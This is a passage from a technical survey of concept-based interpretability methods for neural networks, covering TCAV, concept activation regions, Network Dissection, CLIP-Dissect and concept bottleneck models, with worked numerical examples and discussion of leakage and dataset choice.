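This requires a step of v₁ to have the same effect in the later layer, whatever the input. Most networks contain operations that prevent this, such as the common one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With that operation, a step from 1 to 2 adds 1 in the next layer, but a step from −3 to −2 adds nothing, so v₂ would have to be both 1 and 0. Scores from two layers can therefore differ without either being a mistake. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing scores for several layers, but users still have to decide what to conclude when the scores differ.

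### Concepts that are not a single direction

TCAV assumes that a flat boundary can separate the positive examples from the negative ones. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that there is no reason to expect this, because the network never saw the concept labels in training. In their example, a network sorts pictures of tigers, lions, cows and zebras. If the four classes lie at the corners of a square, with tigers at (0, 0), zebras at (1, 1), lions at (1, 0) and cows at (0, 1), a straight line can cut off any single corner, so the network can recognise all four animals. But no straight line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones.

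Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. Their method scores each point by its average closeness to the positive examples minus its average closeness to the negative ones. If closeness is e^(−d²), where d is the distance between two points, the score at the zebra corner is

(1 + 0.14)/2 − (0.37 + 0.37)/2 = 0.57 − 0.37 = 0.20,

and at the cow corner it is −0.20. The concept activation region is the part of the space where the score is positive. In practice, a support vector classifier draws the boundary, because it needs to keep only some of the examples. If closeness depends only on distance, rotating all the activations leaves the explanation unchanged.

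The region handles the square example, but the new score is the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the region and, unlike the TCAV score, uses no gradient. So "grass" could score high for "zebra" even if the network doesn't use grass to recognise zebras. Crabbé and van der Schaar report that their scores agree better with human concept annotations than TCAV scores do. We would expect this of a score that measures which concepts are present, but it is little evidence of which ones the network uses.

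It's also unclear how often assuming a single direction causes problems. Tětková and colleagues trained vectors and regions on the same data and found that their accuracies were very similar. In later layers, the two gave the same answer for more than 80 per cent of examples. They take this as evidence that the choice matters little, but two classifiers that are each right 90 per cent of the time must agree on at least 80 per cent of examples, so the overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. Regions did better in a test of whether pictures of a sub-concept, such as "apple", fall under the main concept, such as "fruit". In that test, the results for vectors varied widely from layer to layer.

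### Correlated concepts

Yeh and colleagues describe a network whose output depends only on whether an animal is black or white. In its data, 90 per cent of the cats are white and 90 per cent of the dogs are black. If we write each animal's activations as (cat, white), with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the cats average (1, 0.9) and the dogs average (0, 0.1), so the vector for "cat" is (1, 0.8). The network's score for "white" has the gradient (0, 1), so the directional derivative is 0.8 for every picture. "Cat" therefore gets a TCAV score of 1, even though species doesn't affect the network's output.

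A user can fix this by collecting as many pictures of black cats as of white ones, and doing the same for dogs. Then the vector is (1, 0) and the derivative is 0. But only a user who already suspects that colour is a problem would think to balance the examples this way. The fix also relies on the network storing species and colour as separate numbers. If it had learned a single number for both, no choice of pictures could separate them.

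Nicolson and colleagues call such vectors entangled and recommend comparing the vectors of related concepts for similarities that shouldn't be there. To study the problem, they built Elements, a dataset of artificial images in which they control the colour, size, shape and texture of every object, so they know which concepts occur together in training. In the skin cancer case, they concluded that entanglement made the explanations impossible to interpret.

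A more direct remedy is to change the concept in the input and see how the output changes. The causal concept effect, which Yeh and colleagues review, is the average output with the concept present minus the average output with it absent, everything else being equal. Turning white cats into white dogs would leave the network's answers unchanged, so the effect of "cat" would be zero. To edit the concept alone, the user usually needs a simulated environment or an image generator, which is another model they must supply and trust.

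### How much the pictures matter

Even with clean labels, two collections of pictures can define the same concept differently. Tětková and colleagues trained vectors for "bicycle", "bottle", "cat", "potted plant" and "sheep" on pictures from Wikimedia Commons, a free media archive, and then on Pascal VOC, an older collection labelled by hand. The two vectors for each concept had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.35 in one version of the network, and 0.2 to 0.5 in a version with further training for classification. In later layers, the Wikimedia vectors still classified the Pascal pictures fairly well, with accuracies of 65 to 85 per cent in the first version and 73 to 97 per cent in the second.

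Many different directions can separate pictures with cats from pictures without them. The choice of direction doesn't matter for classifying the pictures, but the TCAV score depends on it. If gradients pointed in random directions, two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.5 would give derivatives of opposite sign for a third of the images, and two with a similarity of 0.2 would do so for 44 per cent. Real gradients aren't random, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much the results from two correctly labelled collections could differ.

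Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that different probe datasets led to very different explanations. They also found that the concepts are often harder for networks to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. A concept that a classifier can barely detect is a poor explanation for a reliable prediction of "zebra", so they recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn. In their user studies, explanations became much less useful with more than 32 concepts, while existing methods use hundreds or thousands.

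Tětková and colleagues tried 30, 50, 200 and 1,000 pictures per concept and found that accuracy was highest with 1,000. With 30 or 50, it was fairly low for some concepts and fluctuated from layer to layer. It stabilised above 200. Thirty pictures may be enough for a distinctive concept, such as the arms that tend to appear in pictures of dumbbells, but this isn't reliable.

A small set of examples is also easy to tamper with. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2022) made slight, carefully computed changes to the example pictures without changing the network. TCAV results then indicated that stripes were unimportant for zebras, or that corgis were important for honeycombs. The effect varied by concept, class and layer, but it held across 70 different sets of random negatives. The same altered pictures also misled a second interpretability method.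 Changes computed on one network worked to some extent on others, so attackers don't need a copy of the network they are targeting.

Brown and Kvinge call the examples a single point of failure. This matters most when the person who supplies the examples has an interest in the result, such as when a company gives an outside auditor both the network and the pictures for testing it. An auditor can avoid that risk by collecting new pictures, but this takes more work.

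### Gathering the examples automatically

Most of the work in this approach is collecting and labelling the examples. Yeh and colleagues note that this can take too much work, and that labelling may be impossible. Existing datasets provide some of the labelled examples, and *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) lists about fifteen image datasets that researchers have used for this purpose. The form of the labels must also suit the method. TCAV requires a yes or no for each picture, other methods require outlined regions, and some require a number for concepts that come in degrees.

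Tětková and colleagues use knowledge graphs, which are databases of things and the relations between them. A user types "house" into the program and chooses whether it means the building, the television drama, the style of music or the House of Representatives. The program then shows some pictures. If their range is too narrow or too broad, it offers a more general concept such as "building" or more specific ones such as "cottage" and "tree house". The user may add sub-concepts, and the program then downloads everything that Wikimedia Commons lists under the chosen entries.

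For cats, this produced 31,158 pictures, while Pascal VOC has 1,080. For four of the five concepts that the team compared, concept vectors trained and tested on the downloaded pictures were more accurate than those trained and tested on Pascal VOC. For text, the program uses sentences from the Wikipedia article on the concept. These labels are less precise, since a sentence in the article on cycling may be about the founding date of a club.

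The user still picks the concept, its sense and its breadth. Breadth matters. In one text network, the vectors for fruit and its sub-concepts had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.33 for sport and its sub-concepts and 0.21 for unrelated pairs. A vector for a concept as broad as "sport" therefore fits any particular sport rather loosely. The concept also needs an entry in the graph, with enough pictures there. The team dropped sub-concepts with fewer than 50 examples, and "tow truck" had 128 pictures and 55 sentences. The team also suggests specialised graphs for fields such as medicine.

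Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, go further and let other models choose the concepts too. ConEx works in five stages:

1. GPT-4o, a language model, writes a list of visible attributes for each class. For "golden retriever" these included floppy ears, a thick tail, a black nose and a friendly expression.
2. GroundedSAM, a model that finds and outlines whatever a piece of text describes, looks for each attribute in pictures of the class.
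3. A filter keeps the attributes that appear in at least 15 per cent of the pictures and meet a threshold of 20 per cent for how well the outlines cover the object.
4. For each remaining concept, the program takes 100 outlined pieces that show it and 100 that show other concepts. The concept vector is the difference between their average activations.
5. To see how much a concept matters for one picture, the program blanks out the places where it appears. If the probability of the class falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the concept's weight is (0.9 − 0.6)/0.9 = 0.33.

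The result is a heat map that can be split by concept. For ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs for training image classifiers, the process left 3,602 concepts, more than anyone would want to assemble by hand.

Cutting out the pieces seems to produce better vectors. On average, vectors built from outlined pieces had a similarity of 0.68 to new examples of their concept, compared with 0.59 for vectors built from whole pictures, probably because whole pictures include the background. Elisha and colleagues also showed 58 people a picture with one concept highlighted and asked which of five explanations matched it, allowing up to three choices. People chose correctly 72 per cent of the time with ConEx and 58 per cent with ACE, which finds concepts by clustering pieces of images. This shows that people can recognise the concepts. To test whether the heat maps reflect the network, the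 team revealed each picture's pixels in order of claimed importance and recorded how quickly the class score recovered. On ImageNet with a standard network, ConEx scored 59.1, slightly more than the 58.0 scored by the best of eight existing heat-map methods.

Elisha and colleagues describe ConEx as working without human supervision. Nobody labels pictures, but a user needs a language model that can describe what the classes look like and a segmentation model that can find the attributes. The user also has to choose two thresholds, a layer and a number of examples. Elisha and colleagues report that looser and stricter thresholds both made the heat maps less faithful to the network, and they warn that the language model's social biases could end up in the explanations.

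The chosen concepts may also leave out background features that the network uses. GPT-4o lists what a golden retriever looks like, and the filter favours attributes that cover the dog. If a network recognised retrievers by the lawns they tend to stand on, "lawn" would probably never make the list. Elisha and colleagues suggest that concepts people recognise may reduce the influence of misleading correlations, such as those with the background. That would help if the aim were to make the network rely on the dog, but an explanation should reveal that the network relies on lawns, and a list of dog parts could hide this.

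### Concepts the user never tests

TCAV gives results only for concepts that a person or a language model has proposed, no matter how the examples are gathered. Kim and colleagues accept in general terms that no translation into human concepts will cover everything in a network.

Defining concepts by labelled examples lets a user test any concept at any time, without having planned for it before training. This suits people who already have a definite hypothesis, as in most of the applications that Yeh and colleagues list. Researchers have tested whether the texture of cell nuclei affects a network's detection of tumour tissue, whether the eye of a storm affects recognition of Category 4 cyclones, and whether certain painkillers affect predictions of kidney injury. In each case, the field already had a short list of likely factors, and the experts would have struggled to use a list of 3,602.

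A negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one, even for a user with a good hypothesis. If "nuclear texture" fails the test, the network may not use the concept, or the examples may have been too few or too mixed, the concept may not lie along one direction, or the user may have picked the wrong layer. The linear classifier's accuracy on new pictures helps to distinguish these explanations. Low accuracy suggests a problem with the vector. If accuracy is high but the concept has no effect on the class score, it is more likely that the network registers the concept without using it.

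The approach is much less suited to an open-ended audit, because the auditor has no single hypothesis to test. In the caption experiment, "caption" was an obvious concept to test because Kim and colleagues had added the captions themselves.

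## Matching single units to a dictionary of labelled image regions

An auditor with no hypothesis to test can start from the network's units and compare each one with a long list of concepts. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for doing this with convolutional image classifiers, where a unit is one channel of a layer. For each image, a unit produces a small map with one activation per location, and high values show where the unit responds most strongly.

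The comparison requires a dictionary of images with labelled regions. Bau and colleagues built one, called Broden, by merging five existing collections. It covers 1,197 concepts and, according to *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018), contains over 60,000 images. The concepts are objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and eleven colours. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, while the others apply to individual pixels. One pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

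The method then has five steps:

1. Run every Broden picture through the network and record the unit's maps.
2. Find the value that only 0.5 per cent of the unit's activations exceed, counting all locations in all pictures. This is the unit's threshold.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the picture and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept by the number that are either marked or labelled with it. The result is the overlap score, also called intersection over union.
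5. Give the unit the label with the highest score, and call it a detector for that concept if the score is above 0.04.

With M(x) for the marked pixels of picture x and L(x) for the pixels labelled with the concept, the score is

overlap = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|,

where the sums run over the pictures that have labels of the relevant kind.

Suppose the dictionary has four pictures of 50 by 50 pixels, or 10,000 pixels in all. The unit then marks the top 0.5 per cent, which is 50 pixels.

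| Concept | Labelled pixels | Marked and labelled | Marked or labelled | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 100 | 30 | 50 + 100 − 30 = 120 | 0.25 |
| Car | 600 | 45 | 50 + 600 − 45 = 605 | 0.07 |
| Grey | 2,000 | 50 | 50 + 2,000 − 50 = 2,000 | 0.025 |

The method labels the unit a wheel detector. "Grey" fails even though every marked pixel is grey, because 50 pixels can cover at most 2.5% of a concept with 2,000. The cut-off is lenient for smaller concepts. A concept with 80 labelled pixels would pass with an overlap of 6, since 6/124 = 0.048, although the other 44 marked pixels lie outside it. Bau and colleagues report that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors but not how networks rank against one another, so the absolute number means little unless the cut-off is also given.

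### How many units find a match

Bau and colleagues asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the labels given to units in AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained here to recognise 205 kinds of scene. The raters saw fifteen pictures per unit, with the most active regions highlighted. The test covered only units for which people had already agreed on a written description. The last column below is the share of units with such a description multiplied by the share of labels that raters accepted.

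| Layer | Units with an agreed description | Human descriptions accepted on a second check | Network Dissection labels accepted | Accepted labels as a share of all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% | 22% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% | 28% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% | 35% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% | 40% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% | 54% |

About half the units in the last of these layers had a label that raters accepted, compared with about a fifth in the first. The raters saw only the image regions that activated each unit most strongly, so they couldn't tell whether its label also fitted regions that activated it more weakly.

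*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) compares networks by counting the distinct concepts that at least one unit in a layer matches. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The paper acknowledges that this count may favour large networks, and dividing it by the number of units puts VGG first. Networks trained on scenes matched more concepts than networks trained on objects, probably because a scene contains many objects.

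In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG network trained on scenes. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 93 concepts, made up of 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several units can match the same concept, so the number of matched units may be higher. A fairly good detector can have a low overlap score. One unit's score for aeroplanes was only 0.09, but a threshold on its activation distinguished aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. The unit had become an aeroplane detector although the training data had no label for aeroplanes.

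To see which units the network uses, the 2020 team set units to zero and measured how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all others. For ski resorts, the four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowered accuracy from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5, close to guessing. With only those 20 left in the layer, accuracy was still 77.7 per cent. This test requires no further concept labels, and it makes the units' names much more useful for explaining an output.

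The share of named units is still a poor measure of what a layer has learned. Bau and colleagues showed this in 2017 by randomly rotating the activations of a 256-unit layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts matched by units fell by 80 per cent, yet a network that reverses the rotation in its next step gives exactly the same answers as before. The result also supports examining single units, since they match concepts far more often than random mixtures do.

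### What dissection misses

Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" and the leg of a wooden stool as examples of concepts missing from Broden. The leg covers too little of a chair to score well for "chair". For a unit that responds to one of these concepts, the method may report no match or assign a neighbouring concept. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes a unit that Network Dissection labels "bullring" but that responds to sports fields in general. Broden supplies the labelled regions for everyday photographs, but someone with a network that analyses X-rays would have to outline and name the regions in a new set of images.

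The threshold discards 99.5 per cent of a unit's activations. If dogs cover 300 of the 10,000 pixels in the example, a unit that marks 50 pixels must miss at least 250 of them. Fong and Vedaldi found that even the best single unit for a concept had no overlap with it in many pictures, often because no activation exceeded the threshold. But lowering the threshold makes units mark larger areas, which favours concepts that cover large areas. When Zhou and colleagues used a loose threshold, a unit that responded to paintings and another that responded to horses both got the label "brown".

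Network Dissection also misses concepts that several units represent together. Suppose one unit marks 50 pixels on the heads of the dogs and another marks 50 on their legs. Each scores 50/300 = 0.17 for "dog", while the two together score 100/300 = 0.33. Fong and Vedaldi tested for this by learning a weight for every unit in a layer. With Aₖ for the activation of unit k, Tₖ for its threshold and wₖ for its weight, the combination marks a pixel when

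Σ wₖ × [1 if Aₖ > Tₖ, otherwise 0] > 0.

They trained the weights on labelled pictures for each concept, then compared the weighted combination of units with the best single unit on other pictures. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the combination did at least as well for 92 per cent of concepts in the first layer and 76 per cent in the fifth. When the task was only to decide whether a picture contained the concept, the figures ranged from 85 to 90 per cent.

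A combination can copy the best unit by giving every other unit a weight of zero, so doing "at least as well" is an easy standard to meet. The size of the improvement is more convincing, with combinations scoring up to four times as high as single units for some colours. Where single units did better, the concept usually had few training pictures or covered less than 1 per cent of the image. In the fifth layer, combinations marked pixels best with 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

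A unit can also respond to several concepts. One in the fifth layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, but Network Dissection reports only each unit's top label. In the first layer, about 15 per cent of the units were the best single match for at least 20 concepts each. Some overlap is unavoidable there, because the layer has only 64 units for 682 concepts.

The learned weights form a direction in the layer's activations, much like a concept vector, but the later layers may not use that direction. The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues provides evidence that doesn't depend on these weights. In a network that generates pictures of churches, they switched off the 20 units that best matched trees. The area covered by trees fell by 53 per cent, so almost half of it didn't depend on those units.

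### Combining labels

Mu and Andreas keep the dictionary but let a label be a logical formula. Their program combines concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and scores each formula by dividing the number of pixels it shares with the unit by the number that either one covers. Suppose "water" covers 120 pixels and a unit marks 50, of which 40 are water. "Water" then scores 40/130 = 0.31. If 60 of the water pixels are blue and the unit marks only 5 of those, "water AND NOT blue" covers the other 60 water pixels. The unit marks 35 of them, so the formula scores 35/75 = 0.47.

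There are too many possible formulas to try them all, so the program starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each by one concept, keeps the ten best results and repeats. For the last convolutional layer of a ResNet trained on scenes, the average score rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. For the "bullring" unit, the score rose from 0.05 to 0.17, with a formula that included baseball fields and tennis courts but excluded football fields.

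Longer formulas can raise the score without making an explanation better, because each extra term gives the program another chance to fit the unit. Mu and Andreas therefore inspected the formulas for 128 units by hand. They judged that 69 per cent of the units had learned a meaningful combination and that 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated things. One of the meaningful combinations, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", makes sense only to someone who notices that all three have vertical rails, which Broden doesn't label. Formulas can therefore make up for some missing labels, but the user sometimes has to work out what the combination means.

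The same method works on text, without any outlined regions. Mu and Andreas applied it to a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, using common words and parts of speech as concepts. One unit responded when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second, and pushed the answer towards "contradiction". When well-explained units were active, accuracy tended to be higher in the scene network but lower in the text network. Because the text concepts were only simple word features, the method best explained the units that relied on crude shortcuts. This helps find faults, but it means that a high overlap score isn't in itself a sign of a good network.

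### Using the whole range of activations

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) removes the need to choose a threshold for which activations count. Its program groups all of a unit's non-zero activations into clusters, from low to high, and finds the best formula for each cluster. The user still needs the labelled regions and must now choose the number of clusters. With five clusters, each unit can have five different labels, one for each range of activations, and a layer of 512 units produces 2,560 formulas to read.

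The lower ranges are worth reading only if the network uses them. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) describes a test that blanked out one range at a time and measured how much the predictions changed, and concludes that networks use activations of every size. But the same work ran the method on untrained networks to find out why certain labels kept recurring. It concludes that these labels belong to "unspecialized activations", which have no link to a specific behaviour and matter less than the others. A user who reads all five labels for a unit should therefore expect some of them to reflect little of what the network has learned.

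### Replacing the regions with a word list

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) does not need labelled regions. The user supplies unlabelled pictures and a list of words, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, calculates how well each word fits each picture. The program averages the unit's activation map into one number per picture, then looks for a word that fits the pictures with the highest numbers.

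A word that fits everything would be a poor label, so the method favours words that fit this unit's pictures better than those of other units. In a simplified form, the score is

log(fit to this unit's top pictures) − log(average fit across the layer's units).

Suppose a unit's two top pictures show zebras. For each picture, CLIP assigns a probability of 0.5 to "animal" and 0.4 to "zebra", so the fits are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the averages across the layer are 0.2 for "animal" and 0.01 for "zebra", dividing each fit by its average gives 1.25 and 16, so the unit is labelled "zebra".

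Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on the final-layer units of a scene classifier. Each of these units stands for one class, so the class name is its correct label. With Broden's concepts as the word list, CLIP-Dissect labelled 58 per cent of 267 such units correctly, and Network Dissection labelled 44 per cent correctly. CLIP-Dissect also labelled five layers of a ResNet in under 4 minutes, compared with more than 4 hours for Network Dissection and well over 14 hours for logical formulas.

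Hidden units have no correct labels to check against, so Oikarinen and Weng judged the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen units and found a good match for 65.5 per cent on average. Single words may be too simple to describe some of the others. Oikarinen and Weng also note that some units do different things at different levels of activation. CLIP-Dissect doesn't solve the threshold problem either, because in practice it uses only the 100 pictures with the highest activations.

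The method removes most of the labelling but relies on CLIP, which may not work well for specialised material such as astronomical images. Accuracy also depends heavily on the user's choice of pictures and of the formula for comparing words with activations. With the 1,000 ImageNet class names as the word list, accuracy on final-layer units was 95 per cent with pictures from ImageNet and 46 per cent with pictures from CIFAR-100, a collection of small images. With ImageNet pictures and a simpler formula, accuracy was 16 per cent. Averaging a unit's activation map also discards where in the picture the unit responded, which makes simple patterns harder to identify.

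This method has the advantage of not needing pictures that contain the concept. With CIFAR-100, which has no pictures of dogs, it gave the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units by using pictures that only partly resembled dogs. Network Dissection would score zero for every breed with the same pictures.

### Newer dictionaries and transformers

Having another model draw the regions is a middle option between drawing them by hand and using a word list. The 2020 version of Network Dissection did this with a segmentation model that recognised 1,825 concepts. Nobody had to label the pictures being examined, but people had labelled the segmentation model's training data, and units could only be given names from its vocabulary. The model was also often wrong, and the regions it drew for objects had an average overlap of only 23 per cent with the correct ones.

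*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) also uses regions drawn by models, and lets the user add or remove concepts after seeing the first results. The program then redraws only the regions affected by the change. Adding a missing concept therefore takes much less work, if the user notices that it is missing and the model can find it.

A search for formulas that keeps only the ten best at each step can discard the start of what would have become the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) proposes a search that is certain to find the formula with the highest overlap. According to the paper, a dictionary of 1,105 concepts and three logical operators gives about 12 billion formulas with up to three concepts. The guarantee would rule out a poor search as the reason for a low score, but a score could still be low because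 the dictionary lacks the right concepts.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) extends the idea of a unit to any single number computed from the input, including the value of a concept vector or a sparse autoencoder feature. A user can therefore apply the matching step to directions that combine many neurons, which helps when a concept is spread over several neurons.

How well the method suits transformers, the design behind most current language models and many image models, depends on the version. *CoSy* (2024) describes Network Dissection and the logical formulas as suited mainly to convolutional units, because both compare activation maps with labelled regions. CLIP-Dissect needs only one number per image, so it can label units in a vision transformer, and Oikarinen and Weng show examples. They measured accuracy on ResNets, but the final-layer test would also work on a transformer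 that classifies images, since its class names would again provide the right answers.

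## Networks trained on concept labels, from people or from other models

A user who has concept labels can also use them during training, so that the network has to compute named concepts before its answer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea and showed how to apply it to almost any network. One layer is resized to have one unit per concept, and a term added to the training loss pulls each unit's value towards its concept's label. The later layers receive only those units' values.

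Every training input x therefore needs concept labels c as well as the correct answer y. If h predicts the concepts and g turns them into an answer, the loss for one input is

loss = task loss(g(h(x)), y) + λ × Σ concept loss(hⱼ(x), cⱼ),

where the sum runs over the concepts and the user chooses λ. Suppose a change to the network lowers the task loss by 0.02 and raises the summed concept loss by 1. With λ = 1 the total rises by 0.98, so training moves away from the change. With λ = 0.01 the total falls by 0.01, and training favours the change although the concepts have become less accurate.

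Training h and g together in this way gives a joint bottleneck. In a sequential bottleneck, the user trains h on the concept labels first and then trains g on h's predictions. In an independent bottleneck, the user trains g on the true concept labels, so g receives predicted concepts only when the network is in use.

### Birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested all three on two tasks, one of which was grading arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 patients. Besides the grade, radiologists had recorded 18 signs, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The team used 10 of these signs as concepts and dropped the other eight because they were absent from at least 95 per cent of the training data.

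The other task was to recognise 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs. Crowdworkers had marked the photographs for 312 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The labels were noisy because each came from a single non-expert, and people disagreed about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If workers had ticked "black wings" for 40 out of 60 crows, all 60 crows got the label. They then kept only the 112 attributes that at least 10 species shared.

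The vote removes noise, but it also replaces each photograph's labels with those of its species. A crow whose wings are behind a branch is still labelled "black wings", and males and females of a species get the same labels even where their plumage differs. A network can match these labels by recognising the species and reproducing its attributes, without using the pixels that show the wings. Sinha and Zhang describe a related finding from *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), where heat maps for individual concepts also highlighted irrelevant areas such as the background.

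| Network | Error in knee grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Species wrong | Bird concepts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3%, using linear classifiers on its activations |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy in grading knee X-rays. Radiologists decide the grade from the same signs that the network uses as concepts, so the concepts nearly determine the grade. The ordinary network was the most accurate at identifying bird species, which are not defined by the 112 attributes that crowdworkers labeled.

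The last column overstates how much information the ordinary network carries about the attributes. A bird has about one in ten of the attributes, so a classifier that always answers "no" would be wrong only about 10 per cent of the time. The F1 score, which ignores correct "no" answers, shows a wider gap, with 0.77 for the ordinary network and 0.92 for the bottlenecks.

Koh and colleagues also simulated a user correcting concepts while the network is in use, by replacing predicted concept values with the true labels and having g recompute the answer. On the knee data, correcting two concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections helped the independent bottleneck most, since its g had learned from true concept labels. In the joint network trained on the knee data with λ = 0.01, the concept values matched the labels so poorly that correcting them increased the error slightly.

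For the birds, accuracy didn't rise much until several groups of attributes had been corrected. The team acknowledges that these results are optimistic, because they depend on experts never making mistakes and on all birds of a species looking alike. The corrected values came from the table of species, so a user who supplied them all would nearly be giving the network the answer.

### When a concept is missing

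When a bottleneck has too few concepts for its task, and the concept values carry only the information their names describe, the predictor g lacks information it needs and accuracy falls. If accuracy stays high, the concept values must also be carrying the missing information to g, which is called leakage.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, produced the second outcome in a small artificial dataset. Each example had three independent coordinates, and the label was "yes" if at least two of them were positive. The network had concept labels for only two coordinates. Half of the time these labels agree and determine the answer. Otherwise the answer depends on the third coordinate, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. The two labels alone therefore allow at most 75 per cent accuracy, but the joint bottleneck exceeded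 90 per cent.

To find where the extra information was, the team tried to predict the missing third concept from each concept value separately. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Both values predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, so the value named after the first coordinate had become partly a measure of the third.

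This is easy to understand under joint training, because the task loss rewards anything that helps with the answer. It can also happen when h is trained on the concepts alone. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so both labels were always "no" and predicting from them would be no more accurate than a coin toss. They trained h on these labels first, then trained g on h's output, and g reached 69 per cent accuracy.

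The information was in the probabilities, because a concept's probability depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". An untidy nine might get 0.02 for "four" and a zero 0.0001. Both count as "no", but g can use the difference to distinguish the nine from the zero. In this dataset, a single number summarising the main variation among the pictures predicted odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy, and the probabilities roughly preserved that number.

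Another of the team's experiments is more convincing, because a concept network that has never seen a positive example is an odd case. They defined meaningless concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of all possible pictures and recording which side each picture was on. With 100 such concepts, g predicted odd or even with 78 per cent accuracy from yes-or-no values and 92 per cent from probabilities. With one concept, the figures were 56 and 59 per cent.

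Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives definitions that separate these effects. Write Cᵢ for the label of concept i, Ĉᵢ for the value the network computes for it, Y for the correct answer, and I for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Then

task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

leakage between concepts: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

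In the digit experiment, I(Cᵢ; Y) is zero because the label never changes, so any information the probability gives about whether the digit is odd or even is leakage. With the random boundaries, the labels contain some information about the answer, so the 78 per cent isn't leakage by this definition, but the further 14 points from using probabilities are.

A user who reads the weights of a network trained on concept labels can draw a false conclusion. The value for "increased tremor" can predict Parkinson's disease well even if tremor itself is not a strong sign of the disease in the data.

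### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair is to round every concept value to 0 or 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts had no bearing on the answer. Accuracy was high with probabilities and fell to about 50 per cent after rounding, as it should. In the random-boundary experiment, probabilities were also more useful to g than yes-or-no values for every number of concepts, although Sinha and Zhang's survey says Mahinpei and colleagues found the opposite, that yes-or-no values leak more.

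Rounding gives each value a clear meaning but does not add concepts missing from the set. Espinosa Zarlenga trained networks to recognise the birds using only 22 concepts. An independent bottleneck, which has very little leakage, recognised 47.6 per cent of the birds correctly. Few people would choose such a network over an ordinary one, so most repairs give g another source of information.

Some bottlenecks include extra units with no concept attached, which are meant to capture whatever the labelled concepts miss. When Mahinpei and colleagues added one to the three-coordinate network, it didn't reliably represent the third coordinate. Its AUC for that concept averaged 0.4 and varied widely between runs. The two named values still predicted the third coordinate with an AUC of almost 0.7, so they remained impure, and the user also had to interpret the extra unit.

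With a **side channel**, g receives the input directly, or an unrestricted summary of it, along with the concepts. This can restore accuracy, but Koh and colleagues point out that a user can no longer cleanly correct a single concept. If the side channel also carries signs of a bone spur, setting "bone spur" to 0 removes only part of the information g receives about it.

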